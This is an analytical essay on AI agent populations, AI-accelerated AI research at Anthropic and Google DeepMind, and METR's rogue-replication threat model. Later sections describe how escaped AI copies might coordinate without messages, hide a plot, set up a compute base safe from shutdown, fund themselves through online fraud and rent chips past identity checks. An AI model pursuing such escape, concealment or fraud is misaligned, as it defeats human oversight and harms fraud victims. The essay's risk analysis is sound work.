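In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents could run on all the AI chips that manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027. They derive the number of chips from forecast shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarce component, and multiply it by the number of agents each chip could run. With the most capable models, the agents would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Since an agent can run for all 168 hours of the week and an employee works about 40, this corresponds to roughly 33 million to 170 million agents running at once.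 With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion. Data centres may not be ready for all of these chips by the end of 2027, so the agents could arrive later than the chips.

The best-known forecast for a single company is much lower. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that a leading company automating its own research would run 300,000 AI copies in early 2027, each producing 230 tokens a second, and 600,000 by the end of the year, each producing 430. Dean's summary instead gives about a million copies for the end of the year. All these figures assume that the company uses only 6 per cent of its compute to run the AI researchers, because running more would leave too few chips for their experiments.

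Dean's copies are also fast. Six hundred thousand of them at 430 tokens a second produce as much text as 26 million workers at 10 tokens a second. A developer can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off in terms of the cost of each token. In one of Dean's examples, a thousand specialised chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The fast copies work 30 times as quickly, but together they produce only about a fifteenth as much text.

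Dean counted memory speed instead of rated arithmetic speed, which is sensible for agents, but the early figure of 300,000 copies seems too high when checked with the worker formula. The early 2027 model has 10 trillion parameters, so that many copies would need about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second. The 400,000 H100e set aside for them have a combined rated speed of 8 × 10²⁰. They could run all the copies only if they used 4-bit arithmetic at twice that speed with almost no waste, or if the model needed fewer operations per token than its stated size implies.

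The figure for late 2027 is more plausible, since Dean expects a model of 2 trillion parameters by then and a million H100e to run it on. The chips would still have to reach about half of their rated 8-bit speed. At 10 per cent of the rated speed, they would run about 116,000 copies at that pace. Dean also assumes that the company will have designed its own chip for running models by 2027, with AI's help.

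### A running copy is not yet a worker

All these estimates count copies or hours, and an hour of an AI's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch AI's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would an employee's. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in November none of six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the group's standard for employees.

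A score of 65 per cent does not mean that a hundred copies do the work of 65 people, because a report with a serious mistake may be useless until somebody finds the mistake, and a second copy may not be able to. More copies help when a job divides into parts that each copy can complete, but no number of copies will complete a plan with an essential step that none of them can carry out.

Some work also has to happen in sequence, so a million researchers cannot finish a month-long experiment in a few seconds. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* argues that such limits could delay runaway progress even if AI had automated research and supplied millions of virtual researchers. The same limits apply to a takeover that depends on building factories or winning people's trust.

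Karnofsky's argument is about future systems with human-level skills, so the shortcomings of today's systems do not refute it. But because of those shortcomings, a count of 100 million agents in 2027 does not imply 100 million capable opponents.

### From many copies to power

Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that the AIs would coordinate against people, and put off explaining why they would. Copies of one model have the same parameters, so they share whatever dispositions training produced. But copies with the same goal can still compete. If each wants to finish its own task, two copies may want the same chips. Models from different developers may have less in common, although Karnofsky thought similar training methods could make them more like each other than like people.

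Copies that share an aim still have to coordinate their actions. Copies working for different customers normally cannot see each other's tasks, and a developer can record the messages they send. They might coordinate without messages if they all reasoned the same way and waited for the same public event. An experiment could test for this by giving separate copies a reason to act together but no way to communicate.

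Identical copies also tend to make identical mistakes. Suppose that *n* copies each estimate whether a plan will work, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Averaging their answers is then only as reliable as averaging this many independent ones:

independent judgements = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a million copies and an invented correlation of 0.2, the result is five. A million copies are therefore much less formidable at strategy than a million people with different experience and training. Copies that search different parts of a program for flaws keep their value, because each one contributes something new.

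Shared errors could help or hinder secrecy. If each copy independently had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a plot on a given day, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a million copies revealed it that day. If the copies behaved alike, they might all keep the secret for much longer. But a test that exposed one copy would probably expose the rest, and the developer could withdraw the model everywhere at once.

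People can switch off a population of AIs if they control its chips. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to electricity, the million H100e in the first worked example need about 1.1 gigawatts, so a population of 100 million AIs might depend on the power supply of one very large data centre. Karnofsky recognised this problem and argued that the AIs would first obtain a base that was safe from shutdown. They might recruit people to rent property and servers for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing ordinary work. He thought such a base could be fairly modest and still house a huge population.

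The number of copies a chip can run depends on the kind of work. Based on the figures for Kimi K2.6, one H100e can run about 71 copies on short requests but fewer than two on very long ones. A hidden base with 10,000 H100e could thus run about 700,000 copies on short requests or 18,000 on very long ones. A hundred million copies would need 1.4 million H100e for short requests and about 56 million for very long ones. The second figure is more than all the chips that makers had sold by September 2026. If the copies need long memories, an escaped population as large as a country's workforce is therefore implausible on present hardware, though one could be as large as a big company's staff.

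If people keep control of the data centres, the copies add to the power of whoever instructs them. Five developers were using about 38 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. A company or government could assign one goal to all the copies running on its chips, so it would not depend on them finding a common goal themselves. The number of copies is stronger evidence for this form of misuse than for an AI takeover, because the company or government already owns or rents the hardware.

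It would have to give up other uses of the chips, though, and customers pay well for those uses. Epoch AI estimated that the world's software engineers would request 200 million to 4 billion tokens of text a second if all those who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. That would keep between 6 million and 114 million copies busy at 35 tokens a second. On very long requests, the chips in the table could run only 14 million copies. A developer that diverted most of its chips to a secret project would have to turn away customers, who would notice.

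Demand could also fall short of supply. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the compute in their forecast served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices are falling quickly, which would narrow the gap.

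Karnofsky considered both situations dangerous. If customers want as many AIs as the chips can run, companies will place them throughout the economy, where they have access to money, software and perhaps weapons. If companies use few AIs and many chips stand idle, a single escaped system could rent the spare capacity and run many copies of itself. But the escaped system would need money and a way to pass as a customer, whereas an AI already working inside a company has chips to run on.

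## Can AI speed up its own development without more chips?

AI systems can do research on AI itself. If they find better methods, the same chips can run more copies of a model, or a more capable one, and those copies can do more research. A software intelligence explosion is progress that accelerates through this loop with little or no growth in hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect software to improve faster than hardware because chip production takes years to expand, while a developer can use a better model in its own research almost at once. They calculate that if AI reached expert level at about today's running costs, one leading developer could use its compute to do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ.

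An explosion of this kind would bring forward the dates in most threat models even if the number of chips stayed the same. Defenders would have less time between one dangerous capability and the next, and analysts who track chip sales would see nothing unusual.

### When progress accelerates

Economists describe research with an equation for how fast software improves. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

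improvement in software per year = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is software quality, or how much the software achieves with a given amount of compute. F is research effort, which combines labour and R&D compute. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort gives twice the progress. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. When φ is below 1, each further 1 per cent improvement takes more effort than the last. The constant θ only sets the scale.

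While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies hire staff and buy chips. Once AI can do all of it, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A. If we ignore R&D compute for the moment, F grows in proportion to A too, and dividing both sides by A gives:

percentage growth per year ∝ A^(φ + λ − 1)

Growth therefore speeds up if φ + λ is greater than 1. Equivalently, it speeds up if r = λ ÷ (1 − φ) is greater than 1. This number, the returns to research effort, is roughly how many times software doubles when research effort doubles. Progress stays steady if r equals 1 and slows if r is below 1. Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy combined diminishing returns of this kind with hardware research and gradual automation. In 2025 Davidson and Daniel Eth, writing for Forethought, applied the condition to software alone.

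The size of r also determines how abrupt the acceleration would be. If λ is 1:

| r | Time each doubling of software takes, compared with the previous one |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer |
| 1.0 | the same |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter |

If the first doubling took six months and r were 1.9, the equation would predict infinitely many doublings in about 21 months. If r were 1.2, they would take about four and a half years. No real quantity can double infinitely many times, so the equation must fail at some point, but software could improve a great deal before then.

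Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation. The estimates use little data, and an error of a few tenths could put the low end of the range below 1.

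### How fixed compute could cap the speed-up

Researchers also have to test their ideas, and most tests in AI need chips. If R&D compute stays fixed while labour grows, the effect depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists represent this with a constant-elasticity function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

F = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

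C is R&D compute and L is labour, each measured as a multiple of today's level, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With C fixed at 1 and unlimited labour, only the first term is left:

maximum F = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The maximum is 2 times today's research effort (2¹) for an elasticity of 0.5, and 32 times (2⁵) for an elasticity of 0.83 (five-sixths).

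| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

These caps are multiples of research effort, and they equal the speed-up in software progress if λ is 1. The speed-up is smaller if work is duplicated. The equal weights are only a convenience. The two caps would be 3.3 and about 410 if compute had a weight of 0.3, and 1.4 and 6 if it had a weight of 0.7. An elasticity close to 1 is therefore compatible with almost any outcome, while an elasticity of 0.5 rules out a large speed-up unless compute has a very small weight.

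After the initial jump, a cap makes progress slow down again, because effort stops growing once it reaches the cap while ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that with σ below 1, software progress can explode only if φ is above 1. It would then also explode with a constant number of human researchers and no AI help, which they consider fairly implausible. With σ above 1, the condition is again that r is greater than 1.

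The intermediate case, σ equal to 1, is called Cobb-Douglas. Effort is then labour raised to one power multiplied by compute raised to another, and the explosion condition becomes r × (labour's exponent) > 1. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. With those values, r must exceed 1.8, and only the top of Ho and Whitfill's range does. This comparison assumes that their r describes labour and compute growing together. If it describes labour alone, it already accounts for part of the limit from fixed compute.

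### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how much compute per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method assumes that a company buys its research as cheaply as it can, so it should use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. If compute per employee rises by a larger percentage than the relative wage, σ is above 1, which means compute and labor are substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies increased their use of it enough to give an estimate of 2.58.

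Their second specification counts experiments instead of operations. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current model. Whitfill and Wu calculate the number of these experiments by dividing R&D compute by training compute. Because models grew so fast, the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, yet wages became a smaller share of spending. If companies spend a growing share of their money on the input that is getting more expensive, they probably cannot replace it with the other. This estimate was −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

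The same data imply that compute would not stop an explosion under one estimate and that it almost certainly would under the other. Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the question. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu set R&D compute at one-third of training compute for every company and year, following a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. The second estimate therefore shows, in effect, only that staff numbers hardly responded to relative prices once model size was taken into account. The one-third ratio is also doubtful, since Epoch AI's figures indicate that OpenAI used most of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments and much less for final training runs.

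The first estimate is sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different calculation, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but this change moves the estimate from above 1 to below 1. With equal weights, an estimate of 0.89 would imply a cap of roughly 300-fold, which is high enough to make little practical difference at first.

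The answer depends heavily on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of frontier size is just as informative, a developer can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one at full size. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind does not change the conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting from small tests, the number of useful experiments would grow even with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues report that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, though nobody knows how far this will continue as frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, which could measure the elasticity far better than company accounts do.

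### Other ways the loop could slow

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) names data and the compute used to run AI researchers as further possible bottlenecks. If any one input is scarce, a more capable model contributes less to the next improvement. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 there will be too little internet text to sustain even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of the answers. Many changes in AI research can also be tested quickly, whereas biologists often have to wait for living things to grow.

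Tasks that AI cannot do also limit how much research can speed up. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at the old speed, research could never go more than ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better AI. Each unit of compute supplies more research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The second effect can keep the loop going if the share shrinks quickly enough. The model deliberately omits limits on experiments and training, so it can't be used to rebut the compute objection.

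Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. Frontier training runs can last three months or more, which would allow at most about four new generations a year, regardless of the number of researchers. A developer can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much improvement this allows.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

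The most direct evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They examined internal benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

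METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

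Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9. That range is a better guide to the uncertainty than the interval, which is based on a single method. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The benchmarks are also close to saturation (the best models already answer most questions correctly), which makes further progress harder to measure.

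METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Applied to the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, that share means AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described early signs that it might soon.

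Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and said that this information could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and how far its findings depended on them. It acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

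The public evidence supports some acceleration fairly well, but it only weakly supports the figure of 80 per cent. METR's staff saw evidence that their readers can't, so their judgement deserves more weight than an outside guess, but anyone who uses the figure in a model of future progress has to take it on trust.

Anthropic had its own stake in the estimate because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher value plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading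 indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From a doubling of progress to a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, draws on it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) to argue that researchers must be getting about ten times as much done if overall progress has doubled.

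Effective compute grows through more training compute or better software. METR found no faster growth in training compute, so software has to account for the whole acceleration. If software normally contributes a fraction *s* of progress and now improves *g* times as fast, then:

2 = s × g + (1 − s), so g = 1 + 1/s

Software must improve 2.5 times as fast if *s* is two-thirds, and 3 times as fast if *s* is a half. Cotra arrives at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

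Software progress depends on experiment compute as well as labour. If the two are equally important and compute stays on its earlier trend, software progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Speeding up software progress by a factor of 2 to 3 would then require multiplying labour by 4 to 9.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of ordinary progress makes the next improvement take 1.5 times as much labour, and that hiring normally supplies the increase. If two years of progress happen in one, the next improvement takes 2.25 times as much labour, but hiring still supplies only a 1.5-fold increase. AI has to supply the remaining factor of 1.5, so an initial uplift of 6.5 would have to rise to about 10 to maintain the pace. Cotra's own estimate is also about 10, though Cotra considers substantially higher or lower values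 plausible.

An uplift of 10 in this sense means that everyone at the company works as if they had ten days for each day that passes outside. Ten times as many employees would help much less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate some of each other's work.

The logic is sound, but the estimated uplift depends heavily on the exponent. Redwood Research attributes two-thirds of progress to software, which means software must improve 2.5-fold. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, this gives an uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3, without allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, which would give uplifts of 3.7 and 21.

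### Checking the uplift against code and surveys

An independent estimate based on code output is lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculates that the Cobb-Douglas uplift to research as a whole would be 8^0.5, or 2.8, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else.

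Kwa's result hardly depends on how easily coding and other research can substitute for each other. If other work is a strict bottleneck, researchers move their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast to produce eight times the output. If coding can replace other work, researchers spend more time on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same output. These effects nearly cancel when output has risen about sevenfold. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, because AI may write longer programs for the same purpose and researchers may ask for code they barely need.

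Code output has since risen much further. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, 2026) reports, citing a securities filing, that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The cancellation no longer holds at that level. Kwa's equations give an uplift of 3.7 if the elasticity between coding and other work is 0.5, 6.7 if it is 1, and about 12 if it is 2. That range includes an uplift of 10, but also uplifts below 5, and every estimate would be lower if some of the code is wordy or barely useful.

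Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12. Such reports deserve caution, because experienced programmers in an early METR trial believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. In a later survey (METR 2026), people reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. Anthropic's staff have stronger models than the people in either study, so they may well gain more, but they would probably still report a larger gain if asked about speed than if asked about value.

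### Did more compute do part of the work?

Karthik Tadepalli accepts METR's estimate of the acceleration but disputes how much of it to credit to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers have more ideas to test, which makes each chip used for experiments more valuable. A sensible developer would respond by giving them more chips. Using Greenblatt's exponents:

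software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI makes labour 4 times as productive, software progress rises 4^0.55, or 2.14-fold. If the developer also uses 4 times as much R&D compute, there is a further gain of 4^0.45, or 1.87-fold, and the total is fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55 per cent of the gain and compute 45 per cent, whatever the size of the uplift. Applied to METR's figure, the split is:

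AI labour: 0.55 × 80% = 44%  
R&D compute: 0.45 × 80% = 36%  
Other causes: 20%

METR's finding about training compute is consistent with this, because the compute used for R&D experiments can grow at a different rate from the compute used for final training runs.

The calculation assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same. This assumption is doubtful when chips are scarce, since the developer has to outbid other buyers or turn away customers. If the cost of an extra unit doubled each time R&D compute doubled, the developer would buy less, and labour's share of the joint gain would rise from 55 to 78 per cent. It would reach about 80 per cent if the cost rose 2.5-fold with each doubling, a figure that also appears in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post.

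Anthropic's spending suggests that it could not have made the full adjustment. Compute was already growing quickly before October 2025, so only growth above that trend can explain an acceleration. To match even a 2.5-fold labour uplift, R&D compute would have had to reach 2.5 times its trend level. Research and training took roughly 60 per cent of Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025. If total compute had stayed on trend, moving every chip to R&D would have raised R&D compute to only 1.67 times its trend level and left nothing for customers. Anthropic's total compute spending seems to have grown somewhat faster recently than the fourfold a year that You reports, but not by enough to make up the difference.

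Tadepalli is therefore probably right that extra compute contributed, but 44 per cent looks too low for AI's share. Spending is only a rough measure of experimentation, and better data may not appear soon. Midway through METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

The dispute is partly about what the percentages mean. If the extra experiments were worth running only because AI had supplied the ideas and the code, the whole gain would disappear without AI, and it is reasonable to credit AI with 80 per cent. If AI had arrived but R&D compute had stayed on trend, only the part due to compute would disappear. Tadepalli's division applies to this second case, which is the relevant one for a regulator thinking about chips.

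It also weakens Cotra's inference. If R&D compute had risen as much as labour, a labour uplift of only 2.5 could make software improve 2.5 times as fast, compared with the 5.3 needed when compute stays on trend. If compute had risen by less than labour, the required uplift would fall between these figures. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find would raise all these figures, but an uplift of 10 looks more like a high estimate than a central one.

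### What a limit on R&D compute would do

Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict R&D compute. If AI makes labour ten times as productive and R&D compute also rises tenfold, research effort rises tenfold. If a rule holds R&D compute constant, the same gain in labour productivity raises effort 3.5-fold under Greenblatt's exponents, and a 1,000-fold gain raises it about 45-fold. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, neither gain would double effort under the same rule.

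A limit on compute would therefore work best where compute is a strong bottleneck, but a software intelligence explosion is least likely there. The limit would do less if AI labour can easily replace experiments, and the danger is greater in that case. In the Cobb-Douglas case it would still delay progress, especially early on, when labour has grown tenfold rather than a thousandfold.

The calculation leaves out the chips needed to run the AI researchers themselves. A rule that counted those chips as R&D compute would limit the number of AI researchers as well as their experiments. The developer could still make each copy of the AI more efficient, so the rule would not completely stop AI from speeding up its own development. An inspector would also have to distinguish copies doing research from copies serving customers, which is the problem Lifland's audited disclosures are meant to solve.

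### AI-led research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic estimates that AI led 26 per cent of its R&D work in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March, according to Chan and colleagues. "Led" means that the AI completed the work on its own with only high-level human supervision. This share is hard to translate into speed. If AI did 26 per cent of the old workload instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A larger gain requires AI to help with the work that people still lead, as it clearly does with code. The gain could also be smaller, because some AI-led work may not have seemed worth doing before AI made it easy.

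In October, Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

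This is useful evidence that a large share of AI-written code does not by itself make models improve faster. It does not refute METR's finding, because the two companies use different indexes, models and ways of working, and Anthropic may have automated more of its research. Google DeepMind's explanation for Argon also fits Tadepalli's view that extra compute can produce gains that look like the work of AI.

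A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He said this in an interview published on 29 November (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). Both statements could be true if the effect appeared after the October analysis. They could also both be true if new ideas were getting harder to find and AI's help made up for it, in which case AI could be contributing a great deal while the index kept rising at its old rate. An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and the next few readings of Google DeepMind's index would show whether its progress has sped up.

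## How much money and hardware could an AI outside human control obtain?

An AI working inside its developer runs on chips the developer pays for, but one that nobody controls would have to find its own. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, November 2024) examines whether it could. The researchers first expected that a lack of revenue would stop such AIs from growing, but after estimating how much money existing illicit markets take in, they found no decisive barrier.

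### From a leaked model to a large population

The path begins when a capable model leaves its developer's control because the developer publishes it, somebody steals it or it escapes. Some copies then run with no person in charge, which METR calls "rogue". They earn money and spend it on hardware to run more copies. The authorities try to shut them down but miss too many, and the surviving population grows large enough to cause serious harm. METR treats a population with more than about 10,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) as dangerous.

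METR calculated that capturing 5 per cent of one existing category of online fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At that share, an income of $200 million implies a market of $4 billion.

This estimate shows that enough money exists, but it is weaker evidence that AIs could take it. Criminals would have similar models, and each fraudster would probably earn less if cheap AI labour became abundant. Banks and potential victims would also respond. The estimate therefore applies better to a small newcomer in today's market than to a large population of AIs in a market that AI has already changed.

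### What $200 million a year would rent

The number of chips an income can rent continuously is:

chips = yearly spending ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours)

At $2 per chip-hour, and with the 16 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates were in operation at the end of 2025:

$200 million ÷ ($2 × 8,760) ≈ 11,400 H100s  
11,400 ÷ 16 million ≈ 0.07%

Both the price and the stock have since risen. SemiAnalysis' index of prices from many sellers, described in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, puts an H100 at $2.82 an hour. Prices can also move quickly. According to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, the trading platform Ornn listed the H100 at $3.28 on 7 September 2026, up from $2.69 a month earlier. Long contracts are often cheaper, but they usually require a prepayment and a seller willing to commit to the customer, so a rogue AI would more likely pay the higher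 short-term prices.

Chip makers had probably sold the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of September 2026. If installation takes three months, about that many will be running at the end of the year.

| Price per chip-hour | H100s for $200 million a year | World stock in operation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 11,400 | 16 million | 0.07% |
| $2.82 | 8,100 | 40 million | 0.02% |
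| $3.28 | 7,000 | 40 million | 0.02% |

At the newer prices, renting 10,000 H100s for a year would cost about $250 million (at $2.82 per chip-hour) or $290 million (at $3.28), rather than $200 million. This difference matters little because the revenue estimate of "hundreds of millions" is so rough. The type of chip could matter more. Ornn's price for an H200, which has the same rated speed as an H100 but more memory, was $4.56 per hour. If an AI needed the extra memory, it could rent only about 5,000 H200s for a year with $200 million.

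### A large workforce with little training compute

Based on the earlier figures for the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, 8,100 H100s could run about 570,000 copies on short requests or 14,000 on very long ones. Even 14,000 copies, running day and night, would run for as many hours as about 60,000 full-time employees work. With a model as expensive to run as GPT-5.5, these numbers would be about a quarter as large.

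According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), an agent can pay for a copy of itself only once its income covers computing, storage and other running costs and leaves a reserve for bad periods. At $2.82 per chip-hour, a copy of Kimi K2.6 working on very long requests costs about $1.60 an hour in chips, or $14,000 a year. A copy working on short requests costs about 4 cents an hour. Simple work could therefore pay for itself at very low wages, but the long, complicated work needed to run a large operation would have to earn considerably more.

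Training is much further out of reach. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 215 times the 8,100 that the rogue population could rent. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, had about 76 times as many. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 8,100 H100s would need about 4.6 years to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run. They could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six months, but only if they were close enough together to train one model and did no other work.

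A population of rogue AIs could keep up with AI progress by switching to newer open-weight models as developers release them. But if the AIs went rogue because they had their own goals, they would have a reason not to hand their hardware to a model that might not share those goals.

The number of copies and the share of world supply will change as chips improve and models grow. The following projection assumes that rental prices fall by a factor of 1.49 a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds chips becoming more cost-effective, and that the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year. It also uses the common rule of thumb that the computation needed to run a model grows with the square root of its training compute.

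| What $200 million a year buys | Now | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| H100e | 8,100 | 27,000 |
| Share of world stock | 0.02% | 0.004% |
| Copies of the same model, very long requests | 14,000 | 47,000 |
| Copies of a model that grows with the frontier, if training compute rises 1.7-fold a year | 14,000 | 21,000 |
| The same, if training compute rises fivefold a year | 14,000 | 4,200 |

An AI population that stayed at today's abilities would therefore grow in number but shrink as a share of the world's computing. Software progress would add to its numbers, because a smaller model could do the same work. A population that kept up with the largest models might shrink in number as well as in share. The least secure assumption is that computing prices will fall, since the price of renting an H100 rose during 2026.

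### Could suppliers shut such buyers out?

An AI has no legal identity, and a company that discovered it was renting chips to one could cut off its access. METR judged that basic identity checks probably would not stop a capable agent. The opposing view is that it is hard to stop AIs from committing crimes but comparatively easy to stop them from spending the proceeds on computing. A larger population of AIs is also easier to notice because it does more.

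However, many companies in many countries rent out chips, and consumer graphics cards are spread far more widely. A strict rule in one country could have no effect on sellers elsewhere.

Suppliers could plausibly keep rogue AIs from getting several per cent of the world's chips. But at current prices, a $200 million population of rogue AIs needs only about 0.02 per cent, and even checks that work well by most standards could let that much through.

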